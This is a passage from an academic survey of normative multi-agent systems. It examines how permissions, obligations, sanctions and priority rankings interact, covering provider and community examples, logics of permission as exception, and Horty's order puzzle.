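U(R, s) = {l₁ ∧ … ∧ lₙ → l in R : l₁, …, lₙ are in s and l is not in s}.

An agent compares two states by the goals left unfulfilled in each. It prefers the state whose set of unfulfilled goals ranks lower in its priority ordering, since higher-ranked sets are worse to leave unfulfilled. If the two sets tie, the agent compares the unfulfilled desires in the same way. The definition covers only selfish agents, so the user does not count the provider's goals among his own.

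A decision set contains one decision for each agent. One decision set dominates another for a given agent if three conditions hold:

- All earlier agents decide the same way in both sets.
- In both sets, the decisions are optimal for all later agents.
- The agent prefers every state that could result from the dominating set to every state that could result from the other.

A decision set is optimal for an agent if no other set dominates it for that agent, and optimal overall if it is optimal for every agent. We find one by reasoning backwards from the last agent. We first work out how the community would react to each verdict, then which verdict the provider would choose given those reactions, and finally what the user should do.

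This definition has an odd consequence when an authority leaves some of its goals unranked. Suppose a parish with no county above it does not rank the goal of its river permission (g6) against the goal of its ban (g2). Fining a riverside walker and letting him go are then both optimal for the parish. If the walker wants to enter the field but wants even more to avoid a fine, entering without being fined dominates both staying out and being fined. The only optimal decision set therefore has him enter and the parish let him go. But the parish's goals don't guarantee that it will let him go, so a prudent walker would probably stay out.

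### Obeying only to avoid a sanction

In Example 5, the bearer would rather do nothing but complies because he dislikes the sanction more. He is obliged to bring about p, which he can do by taking an action x, and he has desires but no goals. The sets of unfulfilled rules show why the authority reacts as the bearer predicts. In the table, "other desires" are those that are not also goals.

| Bearer | Authority | Authority's unfulfilled goals | Authority's other unfulfilled desires | Bearer's unfulfilled desires |
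|---|---|---|---|---|
| does x | does nothing | none | none | not to do x |
| does nothing | counts a violation and sanctions | p | no violation, no sanction | no sanction |
| does nothing | counts a violation only | p, sanction violations | no violation | none |
| does nothing | does nothing | p, count the failure as a violation | none | none |

If the bearer of the obligation does nothing, the goal p is unfulfilled whatever the authority decides. If the authority counts this as a violation and sanctions him, p is the only unfulfilled goal, while each alternative leaves one more goal unfulfilled. The authority therefore sanctions him, provided that adding a goal to a set of unfulfilled goals makes the set strictly worse.

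The bearer would stop complying as soon as he expected the authority not to react, since he doesn't care about p itself.

### Norms about norms

A community above the provider can set norms about the provider's own norms. It might oblige the provider to forbid something, oblige it to permit something, or permit it to do either. Boella and van der Torre reduce all of these to norms about what the provider counts as a violation.

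Let V(x) mean that the provider counts x as a violation by the user, and let W(y) mean that the community counts y as a violation by the provider. (Boella and van der Torre use one letter with labels for both.) The reductions are then as follows:

- An obligation to oblige the user to do x in circumstances q is an obligation on the provider to make V(¬x) true if q holds and the user fails to do x.
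- An obligation to permit x in circumstances q is an obligation on the provider to keep V(x) false if q holds and the user does x.
- A permission to permit x is a permission for the provider to keep V(x) false in those same circumstances.

The provider decides the value of the violation variable V(x), so the community can regulate that decision like any other act. W(V(x)) then means that the community counts the provider's verdict as a violation.

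The reduction can be repeated for any number of levels. If a federation stood above the community, it could oblige the community to oblige the provider to oblige the user to do x. If the user failed to do x and the provider did not count this as a violation, the community would have to make W(¬V(¬x)) true. (The printed formula omits the first negation and so has the community condemn the provider for doing its duty.)

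Boella and van der Torre reduce these norms to verdicts because a norm that nobody enforces has no effect. A community that wants to keep users out of a resource gains little if the provider announces a ban and then ignores every breach. Boella and van der Torre (2003) also state in the abstract of *Local policies for the control of virtual communities* that global policies concern the enforcement of a local norm, not its existence. *Substantive and procedural norms in normative multiagent systems* (Boella and van der Torre, 2008) discusses "procedural norms", which address people with a role in the legal system, such as policemen, and can motivate them to recognise violations or apply sanctions.

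The reduction leaves out what the provider announces, which seems to me a weakness. The obligation to permit x requires nothing until somebody does x. Until then, a provider can publish a ban on x without violating the obligation, even if the ban deters everyone who wants to do x. *A Framework for Contractual Resource Sharing in Coalitions* (Sadighi Firozabadi, Sergot and colleagues, 2004) avoids this problem. In its framework, an enterprise violates its obligation to share a resource if, at any moment in the agreed period, its published policy doesn't cover the obligation, even if nobody asks for the resource. It also violates the obligation if it refuses a request that the obligation supports.

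### A provider that must permit access

In Example 6, a user wants a file and can get it by downloading it. The provider forbids downloads and threatens a sanction, but the community obliges the provider to permit this user's download. The provider has five goals:

- that the user does not download the file;
- to count a download as a violation;
- to sanction violations;
- that the community does not count it as a violator;
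- that nobody damages its system.

The community has the goal of condemning the provider if the provider counts the download as a violation. The provider ranks avoiding damage first, avoiding the community's condemnation second, and counting the download as a violation third.

The user would rather have the file than avoid a sanction, so he downloads it whatever he expects the provider to do. The provider then has two serious options.

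| Provider's decision | Community's reaction | Provider's unfulfilled goals |
|---|---|---|
| lets the user off | none | no download, count the download as a violation |
| counts a violation and sanctions | condemns the provider | no download, avoid condemnation |

The download has already happened, so the goal "no download" stays unfulfilled whatever the provider does. The options differ only in whether the provider gives up the goal of counting a violation or that of avoiding condemnation. Avoiding condemnation ranks higher, so the provider does not count the download as a violation.

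The published calculation includes "no download" in the first set but not in the second. This makes the comparison needlessly hard, because the stated ranking does not cover that goal. Once both sets include it, we can ignore it, as long as adding the same rule to two sets never changes their ranking.

Boella and van der Torre then suppose that the provider believes the user is a hacker who will damage its system. They conclude that the provider now prefers to punish the user and be counted as a violator itself. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the rules they list. Under those rules, damage occurs whenever a dangerous user downloads the file, whatever the provider decides afterwards. "No damage" is unfulfilled under both options, so it can't affect the choice, and the provider should still let the user off.

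We can repair the example by assuming that the damage occurs only if the provider does not treat the download as a violation. The provider can then fulfil "no damage" only by punishing the user. Since "no damage" ranks above avoiding condemnation, the provider punishes him even though the community will condemn the provider for it.

This repair works only if the verdict itself prevents the damage. If the sanction prevents it instead, for example by disconnecting the user, the provider's best option is to disconnect him without counting the download as a violation. This protects the system, and the provider can't be condemned for it because the community required only that V be false. But the user is still disconnected, so an obligation to permit should probably rule out the sanction as well as the verdict. Boella and van der Torre mention sanctions in their informal description of obligations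 to oblige, but their formal definitions include only the verdict.

### Punishing what one has permitted

In Example 7, the provider again forbids access to a resource but permits it in circumstances q. The community wants no exceptions and obliges the provider to count every access as a violation. The provider ranks avoiding the community's condemnation above honouring its own permission, which it ranks above enforcing its ban.

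Suppose the user accesses the resource in circumstances q.

| Provider's decision | Community's reaction | Provider's unfulfilled goals |
|---|---|---|
| honours the permission | condemns the provider | no access, count access as a violation, avoid condemnation |
| counts a violation and sanctions | none | no access, honour the permission |

The provider punishes the user for doing what it had permitted. Condemnation would be worse for it than breaking its word, and honouring the permission would leave a further goal unfulfilled as well. (The printed version again omits "no access" from the provider's unfulfilled goals, and it drops the condition q from the permission and a negation from one of the community's rules. Correcting these slips does not change the result.)

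If there were no community, the provider would have to give up either its permission or its prohibition. It ranks the permission higher, so it would not punish the user. In the river case, this ranking alone settled the verdict. In Example 7, the permission also outranks the prohibition, but the authority punishes the user because it has a third goal that outranks both.

A walker could therefore know a parish's ban, its river permission and how it ranked them, and still be wrong about whether it would fine him. He would also need to know that the county wanted every entry into a fenced field to count as a violation, and how much the parish cared about the county's disapproval. So the argument that an authority's goals must be public for people to rely on its norms also applies to the county's goals.

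The provider's permission still stands despite the community's demand, whereas in Bulygin's game Rex's permission defeats the Minister's ban. The provider could still honour its permission, and would do so if it ranked the permission above avoiding condemnation. This seems closer to how real local authorities behave, since they sometimes defy the authority above them and accept the consequences.

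The user in Example 7 wants access to the resource more than he wants to avoid the sanction, so he uses it even though he expects to be punished. If he had the opposite preference, he would not use it, although the provider had expressly permitted him to.

### Permission, authorization and entitlement

In computer security, "you are permitted to read this document" and "you are authorized to read this document" usually mean the same thing. In their slides on permission and authorization, Boella and van der Torre accept this when there is only one normative system, but they distinguish permission from authorization when a global policy coordinates several systems, as in a virtual community or the European Union.

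The provider that controls the resource grants the permission, and the community grants the authorization. *Permission and Authorization in Policies for Virtual Communities of Agents* (Boella and van der Torre, 2005) therefore treats authorization as a separate role from providing or using resources. A provider may want to delegate this role because the community has more up-to-date knowledge of the whole system.

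An authorization affects the provider only if the provider has issued a permission that is conditional on it, such as "anyone the community authorizes may read this document". With this permission, the provider has the goal of not counting the reading as a violation if the reader is authorized. When the community authorizes a reader, it makes the condition true, and the provider's goal applies. Without such a permission, an authorized user is in the same position as any other user, which is why Boella and van der Torre say that authorization presupposes permission.

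Entitlement is a stronger notion that Boella and van der Torre take from a 2002 paper by Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Marek Sergot. A user is entitled to access a resource if the community obliges the provider to permit it, whatever the provider's own policy is. The user in Example 6 is entitled to access but has no permission, since the provider has issued only a ban, while the user in Example 7 has permission without being entitled to it.

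If an entitlement is only an obligation about verdicts, a provider that never answers a user's request has met the obligation to permit, because it has not counted anything as a violation, but the user still has no file. Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues instead treat an entitlement as a provider's promise to release a resource on request, which is closer to von Wright's claim than to toleration. They hold that an enterprise that owes a partner 100 gigabytes of storage over ten days can't offer 50 gigabytes for the first five days and another 50 for the rest, because the partner may want all 100 at once.

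### What is an unreliable permission worth?

The University of Kent's *Permissions* distinguishes having a permission from granting one, and states that granting a permission obliges the grantor not to frustrate it. Under Boella and van der Torre's definition, a permission gives the provider a goal instead of that obligation. The provider can abandon the goal for a more important one, as it does in Example 7.

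Von Wright doubted that an authority could literally address a prohibition to itself. A provider under a higher authority does not need to, because the community can oblige it to honour the permissions it grants. A permission backed this way is also an entitlement. It is more reliable than a bare permission because the provider now loses something by breaking it, but the hacker case shows that a provider may accept that loss.

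In the model, a permission helps a user only if it changes how the provider is predicted to react. If the provider will honour it, a user who fears the sanction gains access he would otherwise have gone without. If the provider will not honour it, the permission is of no use to him, and he may end up worse off if he relies on it without knowing what the community wants.

The model can't represent a user who thinks the provider will probably honour a permission, because it has no probabilities, but these are easy to add. Suppose the file is worth 10 to the user, the sanction is worth −40, and he keeps the file even if the provider punishes him. If there is a 20% chance of punishment despite the permission, using the permission is worth 10 − 8 = 2 on average. At 25% the permission is worth nothing to him, and above that he does better not to use it. The same permission might still be quite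 valuable to someone facing a milder sanction.

Compensation can make an unreliable promise worth more. In the model, the community may condemn the provider for punishing an entitled user, but this doesn't help the user. Sadighi Firozabadi and colleagues describe contracts that compensate the party that was let down. In one example, a research institute agrees to provide a university with 50 gigabytes of storage in each of two periods. If it falls short in the first period but still provides at least 30, it must provide 90 in the second. The university can then count on either the agreed storage or a larger amount later, and the institute hasn't violated the contract as a whole in either case.

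They also explain why a provider may break a promise without acting in bad faith. An enterprise can belong to several coalitions and publish a policy for each that satisfies its contract, even though it can't honour all the policies at once. They compare this to airlines that sell more tickets than they have seats. A user who checks only the policy addressed to his own coalition would find nothing wrong.

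### Justified exceptions

The provider that punishes a suspected hacker breaks the community's norm for a reason the community might accept. Boella and van der Torre's rules do not take this reason into account, so the provider is condemned like any other violator. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish violations by the argument the violator can offer. In one of their examples, a driverless taxi exceeds the speed limit just to arrive sooner. This is a direct violation without justification, and the institution sanctions it. In another, the taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency, which is a justified exception.

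The institution records a breach in both cases. It waives or reduces the sanction only if the violator offers a justification, the evidence does not contradict it, and the enforcement policy allows a waiver in such circumstances. The norms stay the same. If the justification fails, the case usually counts as a direct violation, although Slavkovik and colleagues have separate categories for unintentional violations, civil disobedience and norm-breaking for show.

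A justified exception is therefore closer to a pardon than to a permission as exception, because the institution still counts the act as a violation. The difference would matter to a provider whose record affects its standing in the community.

Slavkovik and colleagues assume a single normative system and an institution that makes no mistakes, so nobody judges the institution's decisions. Their scheme could still apply to the community's judgment of the provider if we treat the community as the institution and the provider as an agent subject to its norms. The community would record that the provider had punished an entitled user, then decide whether the suspected hacking justified the punishment. The user might reasonably want a say in that decision, especially if he was not a hacker.

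## Could permissions override obligations without any priority ordering?

In the model so far, a permission overrides a prohibition only if the normative agent ranks it higher. Several logicians have instead let a permission defeat a contrary obligation automatically. In the river example, the prohibition would then be removed as soon as the permission's condition held, and the legal system would not have to compare the two.

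### Negative, static and dynamic permission

In 2003, David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre distinguished three kinds of permission in input/output logic, including negative and static permission. An act has negative, or weak, permission if no obligation rules it out. Static permission covers whatever follows from the obligations together with at most one explicit permission. The limit of one is deliberate because, as Olszewski and colleagues point out, Alice may be permitted to drink and permitted to drive without being permitted to drink and drive.

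An act is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would also forbid something that is statically permitted. Suppose a legal system permits people to enter fields beside rivers and prohibits nothing. Nobody has explicitly permitted people to enter fields at harvest time. But a ban on doing so would also cover riverside fields, where entry is statically permitted, so entering fields at harvest time is dynamically permitted. Like Rex's permission to hunt on Saturdays, a dynamic permission limits what an authority can forbid later.

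Hansen and van der Torre note that none of these notions can represent an exception to an existing ban. Suppose the legal system also forbids people to enter fenced fields, and a walker stands at a fenced field beside a river. He has no negative permission to enter, because the ban applies to him. The ban and the permission together yield both "enter" and "do not enter". In the original input/output logics, a contradiction yields every other proposition too, so he is statically permitted to do anything. He is also dynamically permitted to do anything, because whatever else the authority forbids, the obligations already forbid something that is statically permitted.

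### Why a consistency check is not enough

Makinson and van der Torre had already developed constrained input/output logic to deal with contradictions among obligations. Like the first step of the normative agent's procedure, it finds the largest sets of obligations with a consistent output. Hansen and van der Torre show with three norms that this does not create exceptions:

- the general ban, which forbids killing;
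- the self-defence permission, which permits killing in self-defence;
- the officer ban, which forbids killing a police officer even in self-defence.

If the attacker is not a police officer, the general ban is the only obligation that applies. It does not contradict itself, so the consistency check removes nothing. Killing in self-defence is still forbidden, because the calculation never uses the permission.

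If we added the permission to kill in self-defence to the list of obligations, and it overrode the general ban on killing, people would have to kill their attackers. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* gives a milder example, in which traffic law forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. If the exception were an obligation that overrode the ban, every driver who saw the sign would have to turn around.

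### Permissions as constraints

Boella and van der Torre, in *A Logical Architecture of a Normative System* (2006), keep permissions separate but let them limit the obligations. Once the system has classified the facts, their method has three steps:

1. Collect the permissions whose conditions hold.
2. Find the largest sets of obligations whose output is consistent with the facts and with each of these permissions, taken one at a time.
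3. Keep only what follows from every one of those sets.

At the river, the permission to enter is inconsistent with the ban, so the method drops the ban. The method considers permissions one at a time, which protects some obligations. For example, a ban on drinking and driving is consistent with Alice's permission to drink and with her permission to drive, so the method keeps it, although it would be inconsistent with the two permissions combined.

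(As printed, the definition imposes no constraint when no permission applies, so two contradictory obligations would then both stand. Requiring consistency with the facts in every case would fix this.)

The method fails on the officer ban. Suppose a police officer attacks someone who can save himself only by killing the officer. The self-defence permission applies because its only condition is that he is acting in self-defence, whoever the attacker is. The remaining obligations must therefore be consistent with killing. The general ban and the officer ban both require him not to kill, so neither can belong to any of the sets in step 2. No obligation is left, so killing the officer is not forbidden.

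The officer ban never makes a difference under this method, because it applies only in self-defence, where the permission always removes it. In Boella and van der Torre's terms, the ban is weakly redundant.

A legislature could save this approach by rewriting the permission to cover only attackers who are not police officers. But then every exception to a permission requires another rewrite, which was already a problem in standard deontic logic. The rewrite also means a defender must establish that the attacker is not an officer, whereas self-defence alone was enough under the original wording. If nobody knows whether the attacker is an officer, the general ban stays in force.

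A different problem arises when a permission conflicts with two obligations together but with neither alone. Suppose walkers must keep their dogs with them, nobody may be in the field with a dog, and a permission allows a certain walker to enter the field. The two obligations together imply that he must stay out. Dropping either would resolve the conflict, so step 2 gives two sets, each containing one of the obligations. Neither obligation follows from both sets, so he ends up with neither, although giving up one would have been enough, because letting permissions defeat obligations does not determine which obligation to drop.

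Stolpe's *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) also puts permissions before obligations. It cuts back the obligations with a technique from the theory of belief change for giving up a belief while keeping as many others as possible. Such techniques usually need a way to choose between beliefs when giving up any one of several would do, so this approach may reintroduce a ranking. If every applicable permission takes precedence, this approach also loses the officer ban.

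### Ranking permissions and obligations together

Boella and van der Torre's 2008 definition, as presented by Hansen and van der Torre, puts obligations and permissions into the same candidate sets. A set is acceptable if its obligations are consistent with the facts and with each of its permissions separately. The largest acceptable sets are then compared using the priority ordering, and the output contains only what the obligations in the sets ranked highest require.

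Suppose the officer ban ranks above the permission, and the permission above the general ban. When the attacker is a police officer, the two bans together defeat the permission, as they did under the lifting rule. When the attacker is anyone else, the officer ban does not apply, so the permission defeats the general ban.

| Situation | Permissions as constraints (2006) | Joint ranking (2008) |
|---|---|---|
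| no self-defence | killing forbidden | killing forbidden |
| self-defence, attacker not an officer | not forbidden | not forbidden |
| self-defence, attacker an officer | not forbidden | killing forbidden |

The 2008 definition can also reproduce the earlier results for these norms if we rank the permission above both bans. More generally, if every permission ranks above every obligation, then by the lifting rule a set that leaves out a permission it could have included ranks below a set that includes it, even if including it means dropping obligations. For simple norms like these, the constraint method therefore amounts to a joint priority ordering with all the permissions at the top, which an authority using the method cannot adjust.

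### Blocking a ban without establishing a permission

In defeasible logic, rules hold by default, and a superiority relation can make one rule stronger than another but need not rank every pair. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* describes two ways to write an explicit permission: as a "defeater", which can only prevent a contrary obligation, or as a permissive rule, which can also support a conclusion of its own.

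Leaving aside obligations and permissions that are simply given as facts, the conditions for a conclusion are roughly these:

- An act is obligatory if an applicable rule requires it and some stronger applicable rule beats each applicable rule against it. Only an obligation can beat a permission here.
- An act is strongly permitted if an applicable rule permits it and some stronger applicable rule in its favour beats each applicable obligation against it.

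If the permission to kill in self-defence and the general ban on killing are unranked, neither takes effect, because no stronger obligation defeats the permission and nothing defeats the ban. Killing in self-defence is then only weakly permitted. The normative agent reaches a similar result on the cautious reading when the goals behind a permission and a ban are tied.

We can see what each ranking contributes by adding them one at a time.

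| Rankings stated | Self-defence, attacker not an officer | Self-defence, attacker an officer |
|---|---|---|
| none | weakly permitted | weakly permitted |
| officer ban above permission | weakly permitted | forbidden |
| officer ban above permission, permission above general ban | strongly permitted | forbidden |

One ranked pair is enough to preserve the officer ban. The other pair turns the absence of a ban into an explicit permission, which matters if another rule depends on that permission. For instance, a law might require farmers to unlock their gates for anyone with explicit permission to enter. Farmers would not have to do this for a walker whose permission had only blocked the ban.

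The paper's legal example ranks exceptions explicitly. Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids engaging in credit activities without a licence, and the model gives the rule for licence holders priority over the general ban. The paper also proves that an act cannot be both forbidden and strongly permitted if the superiority relation has no cycles and the given facts do not conflict. Computing the conclusions takes linear time, so stating a few rankings does not make the logic impractical.

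### When one kind of norm always wins

*Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2017) gives permissions automatic priority over any norm that forbids the same act. It applies this rule in a system that translates norms, such as rules for robot soccer, into a logic program and then into a neural network. The network has outputs for obligations but none for permissions. Permissions therefore change the ban's condition to exclude the exceptional case.

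They describe this change in two ways, which give different results for the officer ban. The informal description adds to the weaker norm the negation of each condition found only in the stronger norm. The general ban then applies only when there is no self-defence. The officer ban already has self-defence among its conditions, so it doesn't change and still protects police officers. The formal definition adds the negation of all the stronger norm's conditions. The officer ban would then apply only to someone who both is and is not acting in self-defence, and so to nobody.

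The informal version keeps the officer ban in force because the ban is more specific than the permission. In effect, this brings back lex specialis, although the system officially ranks the permission higher. It also means that a permission cannot override a ban with exactly the same conditions.

Both versions have trouble with permissions with several conditions. In the soccer rules, nobody may use their hands, except the goalkeeper inside his own penalty area. Negating the two conditions separately restricts the ban to players who are neither the goalkeeper nor inside their own penalty area. Taken literally, this lets every defender handle the ball there. The exception should remove the ban only when both conditions hold.

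Other systems give prohibitions precedence over permissions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* does this wherever the two partly overlap. It also proves that a more specific prohibition creates an exception to a "discretionary" norm, one that leaves an act optional, regardless of which norm came first. If we treat the self-defence permission as discretionary, the officer ban therefore still applies even if the legislature enacted the permission later.

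Letting prohibitions override permissions by default suits the ban on killing police officers, but not every overlap. Suppose one norm forbids vehicles in the park and another permits ambulances to drive anywhere in an emergency. Neither is a special case of the other, so the prohibition takes precedence and the ambulance has to stay outside. A default in favour of permissions lets the ambulance in, but also allows the killing of the police officer. Specificity can settle the officer case, but for the ambulance the authority has to rank the two norms or write an exception into one of them.

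### What is proved about permissions as exceptions

Olszewski and colleagues survey sixteen input/output logics. For seven of them, they prove that a set of rules derives every strong permission (the same as static permission) that their definition allows. They also prove that in a coherent system everything obligatory is strongly permitted, and everything strongly permitted is weakly permitted. In the simplest version of coherence, each strong permission must be consistent with all the obligations taken together.

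A permission that creates an exception makes the original system incoherent, so a second concept, "obligation with exceptions", is needed. An act is obligatory in this sense if the obligations require it and its opposite is not strongly permitted. For example, if the law prohibits parking but permits it at weekends, drivers must not park on Monday but may park on Saturday, without any ranking of the prohibition and the permission.

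The definition again fails to preserve the ban on killing an officer, because the self-defence permission still applies when the attacker is an officer. Refraining from killing therefore does not count as obligatory with exceptions in that case.

Olszewski and colleagues also claim that adding permissions cannot make a coherent system incoherent under this definition, reasoning that new permissions can only remove obligations. But their proof covers only the permissions that the system already had, and the result fails in some cases if consistency has its ordinary logical meaning.

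Suppose that the law prohibits parking and requires everyone to pay a parish tax. Some of the logics combine these into a third obligation, to pay the tax and not park, but do not allow either part to be derived from it. If the law then permits weekend parking, the obligation not to park disappears at weekends. The combined obligation remains, because its negation, "park or do not pay the tax", is not strongly permitted. Parking on Saturday is now permitted but violates the combined obligation, so adding the permission has made a coherent system incoherent.

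In the original input/output logics, the exception cancels too much. The ban and the permission contradict each other and together imply everything, so at weekends it is strongly permitted not to pay the tax, and nobody has to pay it.

The definition guarantees only that no obligation is the exact opposite of a strong permission. Olszewski and colleagues present obligation with exceptions as a direction for future work and leave its axioms open. They also set aside priorities, hierarchies, defeasible norms and dynamic permission.

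*Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) adds defeasible reasoning to a preference-based logic of conditional obligation. It also shows how to embed the logic's deontic part in constrained input/output logic, which connects two approaches that had developed largely separately. The embedding does not by itself explain how a permission creates an exception, because constrained input/output logic ignores permissions.

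### When is a ranking needed?

An authority does not need its own ranking if it wants every permission to prevail wherever it applies and each permission conflicts with only one obligation at a time. The fenced field example meets both conditions. Treating the river permission as a constraint lets the walker enter and keeps the ban on entering other fenced fields.

Exceptions to exceptions need something more, but not always an explicitly stated ranking. Specificity ranks the three norms about killing, but it doesn't rank norms that overlap, such as those about the ambulance and the park. It also doesn't help when a permission conflicts with two obligations together but with neither alone, as with the walker and his dog, because the agent must then choose which obligation to give up.

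The agent also needs a priority ordering when one authority outranks another. Suppose Rex forbids hunting on Saturdays and his Minister then permits it. If permissions always override obligations, the Minister has repealed Rex's command, although in Bulygin's game the Minister has no power to change it. One could declare the Minister's permission invalid before applying the method, but that already ranks Rex above the Minister.

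If permissions automatically overrode obligations, the model with a normative agent would also be unable to represent some authorities, such as the parish that regularly fines riverside walkers despite permitting them to walk there. A default in favour of permissions, which the agent can override for particular pairs of goals, would avoid this problem and still make most of the ranking unnecessary.

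## What happens when one norm depends on another?

The agent can choose between the goals behind the ban (g2) and the river permission (g6) just by ranking them, because both apply as soon as a walker enters. But some rules, such as the goal of sanctioning violations (g4), apply only because of another rule's result. When one rule depends on another in this way, people can agree on how the norms rank and still disagree about what follows from them.

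### The order puzzle

The standard example is John Horty's order puzzle, which Liao, Oren, van der Torre and Villata analyse in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*. Corporal O'Reilly has orders from three superiors. The Captain orders that the heat be on during the winter. The Major orders that the window be closed during the winter. The Colonel orders that the window be open whenever the heat is on.

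The orders below use w for winter, h for the heat being on and o for the window being open, with 3 as the highest rank.

| Officer | Norm | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Captain | (w, h) | 1 |
| Major | (w, ¬o) | 2 |
| Colonel | (h, o) | 3 |

In winter, the Colonel and the Major give conflicting orders about a window. The Colonel outranks the Major, but the Colonel's order applies only if the heat is on, and only the Captain, who ranks lowest, has ordered it on. The ranking alone doesn't settle whether an order that depends on a weaker one keeps its full force.

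Liao and colleagues compare three procedures for reaching an answer.

Greedy starts from the facts and repeatedly applies the highest-ranked norm whose condition holds, as long as its result contradicts nothing established so far. At first only the Captain's and the Major's orders apply. The Major ranks higher, so the window stays closed. The Captain's order then turns the heat on. The Colonel's order now applies, but it comes too late, because an open window would contradict the earlier result. The outcome is {h, ¬o}. (The formal definition, as printed, would let the Colonel's order in, but the worked example shows the intended test.)

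Reduction starts with a guess about the outcome and checks whether applying the norms produces it. Suppose the guess is {h, o}. Given winter and heat, all three orders apply, so we can drop their conditions and compare only their demands, which are h with rank 1, ¬o with rank 2 and o with rank 3. Greedy adds o first, rejects ¬o, then adds h. The result matches the guess, so Reduction accepts it. The guess {h, ¬o} fails because the same three demands apply and again yield {h, o}. The guess {¬o} fails because the Captain's order would add h.

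Optimization selects norms before working out their results. It goes down the ranking and adds each norm to the set it keeps if the set's output would stay consistent with itself and the facts. It keeps the Colonel's order, which has no effect yet, and then the Major's, which yields ¬o. Adding the Captain's order would yield h and therefore o, which contradicts ¬o, so Optimization leaves it out and the outcome is {¬o}.

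| Procedure | Outcome | Order that O'Reilly disobeys |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | heat on, window closed | the Colonel's (rank 3) |
| Reduction | heat on, window open | the Major's (rank 2) |
| Optimization | window closed | the Captain's (rank 1) |

O'Reilly would disobey the Colonel by turning on the heat with the window closed, even though Optimization adds no order to leave the heat off.

The normative agent's three-step procedure, combined with the lifting rule, gives the same result as Optimization here. Any two of the orders form a maximal consistent set, and the set with the Colonel's and the Major's orders ranks highest. The two methods always agree when the ranking of norms is complete and has no ties, because both compare two sets by finding the highest-ranked norm that is in only one of them and rank that set higher.

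### Hansen's proposal

Hansen's 2007 paper on prioritized conditional imperatives uses a version of the puzzle with higher stakes. Your mother tells you not to drive if you drink. Your best friend tells you to drive if you go to the party, and an acquaintance tells you to have a drink with him if you go. Your mother matters most to you and the acquaintance least.

Under Greedy, you drink and drive, which breaks your mother's instruction, the most important one. Under Reduction, you drink and do not drive, so you let down your best friend to please an acquaintance. Hansen thinks you should clearly drive and not drink. In his view, a method must consider your mother's instruction before you drink, while you can still obey it by staying sober.

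He therefore asks which imperatives the agent could obey together. Roughly, a set of imperatives is obeyable if, given the facts, the agent can avoid violating any of them, including those whose conditions do not hold yet. He adds imperatives to the set in order of rank.

This also gives O'Reilly the best excuse. If he leaves the heat off, he can tell the Captain that turning it on would have forced him to disobey a higher officer. If he follows Reduction, the Major can reply that nobody above the rank of Captain wanted the heat on.

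Liao and colleagues present Optimization as a form of Hansen's proposal, but the two can give different results. One of their examples has two further orders. We can imagine that a General, who ranks highest, wants the window open whenever the heat is off, and that a Sergeant, who ranks lowest, wants the heat off.

Optimization keeps the General's and the Colonel's orders, since neither applies yet, and then the Major's. It rejects the Captain's and the Sergeant's because each would lead to an open window. The outcome is again {¬o}, a closed window. But the heat has to be either on or off, so a closed window violates either the General's order or the Colonel's, the two highest of the five. By Hansen's test, O'Reilly can't obey the General, the Colonel and the Major together, so he gives up the Major's order. He can then keep the Captain's, and he ends up with the heat on and the window open.

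The difference matters for the normative agent because it also has to choose between V and not V. Boella and van der Torre's 2003 model already avoids Optimization's mistake because it compares only complete decisions.

### Avoiding a norm's condition

Both Hansen's proposal and Optimization let an agent satisfy a conditional norm by keeping its condition false. This makes sense for the driver, who respects his mother's instruction by not drinking, but it can give the wrong result in other cases.

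Suppose a court has a duty to hold a hearing (rank 1). If it holds one, a rule of rank 2 requires the hearing to be private and a rule of rank 3 requires it to be public. Optimization keeps the two higher-ranked rules, which conflict only if there is a hearing, and drops the duty to hold one. Hansen's test gives the same result. Greedy and Reduction have the court hold a public hearing, which is surely what most people would expect. This case has the same structure as another of Liao and colleagues' examples, in which Optimization returns nothing.

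The rules about hearings presumably exist to regulate hearings, so a court that cancels the hearing to avoid breaking them has misunderstood them. The result is therefore odd, even though one could defend it on the ground that holding a public hearing breaks a rule of rank 2 for the sake of a duty of rank 1.

Reduction has a different weakness, because it can accept a guess that supports itself. Suppose O'Reilly has an order of rank 1 to turn the heat on (h) and an order of rank 2 to leave it off (¬h). Two further orders require the window to be open (o) if the heat is on (rank 3), and the heat to be on if the window is open (rank 4). Reduction accepts both {¬h} and {h, o}. In the second outcome, the heat is on because the window is open, and vice versa. Greedy and Optimization return only {¬h}.

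There are also sets of norms for which Reduction accepts no guess. Liao and colleagues give an example with six norms. Accepting a result c leads, through the other norms, to a higher-ranked demand for ¬c, but rejecting c removes that demand, so c follows again. A normative agent using Reduction might therefore reach no verdict.

### Chains of norms as arguments

Liao and colleagues also translate the three procedures into formal argumentation, a theory for deciding which arguments to accept when some attack others. An argument here is a chain of norms that starts from a fact. In the order puzzle, one argument runs from winter to heat to an open window, and another runs directly from winter to a closed window. They attack each other because their conclusions conflict.

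To decide which attack succeeds, we need the strength of a whole chain. There are two common ways to measure it:

- By the last link principle, a chain is as strong as its final norm. The chain to the open window then has strength 3 and defeats the Major's argument, which has strength 2.
- By the weakest link principle, a chain is as strong as its lowest-ranked norm, ignoring norms that both chains share. The chain to the open window then has strength 1 and loses.

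Nothing attacks the argument for turning the heat on, so it is accepted in both cases. Last link therefore gives {h, o}, as Reduction does, and weakest link gives {h, ¬o}, as Greedy does.

Liao and colleagues prove that these matches hold for every set of norms with a complete ranking and no ties. The proofs use stable extensions, which are sets of arguments that contain no internal defeats and defeat every argument outside the set. A stable extension may not exist, which is why Reduction can have no outcome.

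To represent Optimization, Liao and colleagues add further defeats to those given by the weakest link principle. In the order puzzle, the Major's argument must defeat the argument for turning the heat on as well as the chain to the open window, because the Captain's order is the weakest norm in that losing chain. When two conflicting chains share their weakest norm, as in the case of the hearing, they add an artificial argument solely to defeat every argument that uses that norm. They prove that, with these additions, the accepted conclusions are exactly those of Optimization.

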